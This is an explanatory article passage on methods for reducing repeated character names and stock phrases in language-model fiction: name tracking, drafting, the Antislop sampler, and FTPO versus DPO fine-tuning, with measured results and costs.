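Tracking mainly helps against favorites that drafting doesn't remove. With drafting alone, Elara remained the most common name throughout a run of 209 stories by Qwen 3.5 9B, at 9% to 12% of the characters. Tracking removed Elara, but Kaelen then became the most common name, at 4% to 6%.

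The 0.4% figure somewhat understates repetition because it counts Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names. About 40% of the names from the drafting method had more than one part, compared with 3% to 5% without intervention. When only first names are counted, the strict version's collision probability was 1.0%, barely below the reviewer's 1.1%. Some of the repetition had shifted to first names paired with different surnames.

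There is little evidence on whether readers like the results. Three people, one of them an author of the study, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. Excluding ties, they judged the strict version's names more natural in 6 of 8 pairs, but the original story more creative in 7 of 10. Either result could easily be due to chance. The strict version repeats names less often than human fiction does, so the researchers recommend the moderate version for a natural level of repetition.

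### Going back when an overused phrase appears

A name is easy to replace because the rest of the sentence can stay the same, but replacing a phrase such as "voice barely above a whisper" may require rewriting the whole sentence. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods for replacing such phrases, one that changes how the software samples words and one that changes the model.

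Both begin with a list of overused words and phrases. The researchers had each model write 2,000 responses to creative-writing prompts, then divided the frequency of each word and each two- or three-word phrase by its frequency in human text. For Gemma 3 12B, the ratio was 85,513 for "Elara" and 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs" (they had removed common words such as "against"). The ratio for "Elara", like Mahapatra's for "delve into", comes from a comparison with general text, where the name is so rare that even moderate use in stories would produce a very large ratio.

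The sampler checks the text after each new token. When it finds a complete banned phrase, it returns to the phrase's first token and reduces that token's probability:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10 × s)

The strength s ranges from 0, which has no effect, to 1, which is practically a total ban. The sampler then draws again from only the tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. If it draws the same token again, it keeps the phrase.

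This allows a banned word where nothing else fits. In the paper's example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 99% and "Mural" 0.05%. At a strength of 0.2, "Tapestry" drops to 0.99%, but "Mural" is still only a twentieth as likely, which is below the chosen cutoff of a tenth, so the sampler keeps "Tapestry".

Forbidding a phrase's first token is much cruder than using the sampler, because it also blocks every other word that starts with that token. If a tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", for example, banning "catatonic" also blocks "cat". With 8,000 banned items, blocking tokens reduced the writing-quality score from 68 out of 100 to 28, while the sampler removed all of the banned phrases without lowering the score. The sampler can also detect sentence patterns, and it eliminated "It's not X, it's Y" from the output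 of a small Qwen model.

### Training the suppression into the model

Every time the sampler goes back, it produces a training example containing the text so far, the rejected token that began the banned phrase, and several acceptable alternatives. If the text so far is the opening of a story about a princess, for example, the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

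Paech and colleagues use these examples in a method called final token preference optimization (FTPO). For each alternative, the main part of the loss is

log(1 + e^(m − gap))

The gap is the alternative's score minus the rejected token's score, and m is the target gap. The weight of this term shrinks as the gap approaches m and reaches zero there. With the default m of 2, the term stops affecting training once the alternative is about 7.4 times as likely as "Elara". Two other terms keep the scores of all tokens close to their original values, but let those of the rejected token and its alternatives change more.

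DPO also learns from such pairs, but it raises the score of only one alternative per example and never stops pushing the two scores apart. The table compares the methods on Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5 judged writing quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the long stories. Vocabulary diversity is relative to the original model's.

| Training | Items on the list | Reduction in banned items | Writing quality | Long stories | Vocabulary diversity |
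|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO clearly did better here, but DPO's loss of quality was partly due to its low penalty strength of 0.1. In a separate test with a list of 1,000 items, raising the strength to 1.0 kept DPO's loss of quality below 1%, and it still removed 74.7% of the banned items, compared with 94.4% for FTPO. On Llama 3.3 70B, FTPO removed only 66%, but the researchers had trained only the output layer because this model deteriorated easily.

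The reduction in banned items doesn't show whether the model has switched to new favorites, because those wouldn't be on the list. The stable vocabulary diversity is somewhat reassuring, but it is measured across the whole text and could miss a few new stock names. The program can run further rounds to find phrases that become common after the first ban, but under the published settings for the 2,000-item list, later rounds add nothing to it.

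Mozo Quesada and colleagues included an FTPO-trained version of Gemma 3 27B in their comparison. Its names had a collision probability of 4.4%, about half the original model's 9.1%. Elara was no longer among the three most common names, but Tiber was still first, though it was given to 47 characters instead of 68. They interpret this as displacement. Since Tiber was already the most common name and became less common, it seems at least as likely that the suppression list was incomplete.

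### What each method requires

Anyone can add a ban to a prompt, and the list of 20 names used only about a third more tokens. Drafting names also works through an ordinary commercial interface, but it more than triples token use. The reviewer uses fewer tokens on average, though the number is hard to predict, ranging from 470 to 16,885 per story.

The Antislop sampler needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also slowed generation by 69% with 1,000 banned items and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues consider these worst cases, because few users would need such long lists. FTPO doesn't slow generation, but it requires the model's weights and a new training run for every version.

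Tracking names also requires many stories. When a person asks for only one, the program has no other stories to compare it with, so a chat service would have to count names across its users. Developers who generate thousands of training stories at once could use the method more easily, and it would keep some of the old model's overused names out of the new model's training data.
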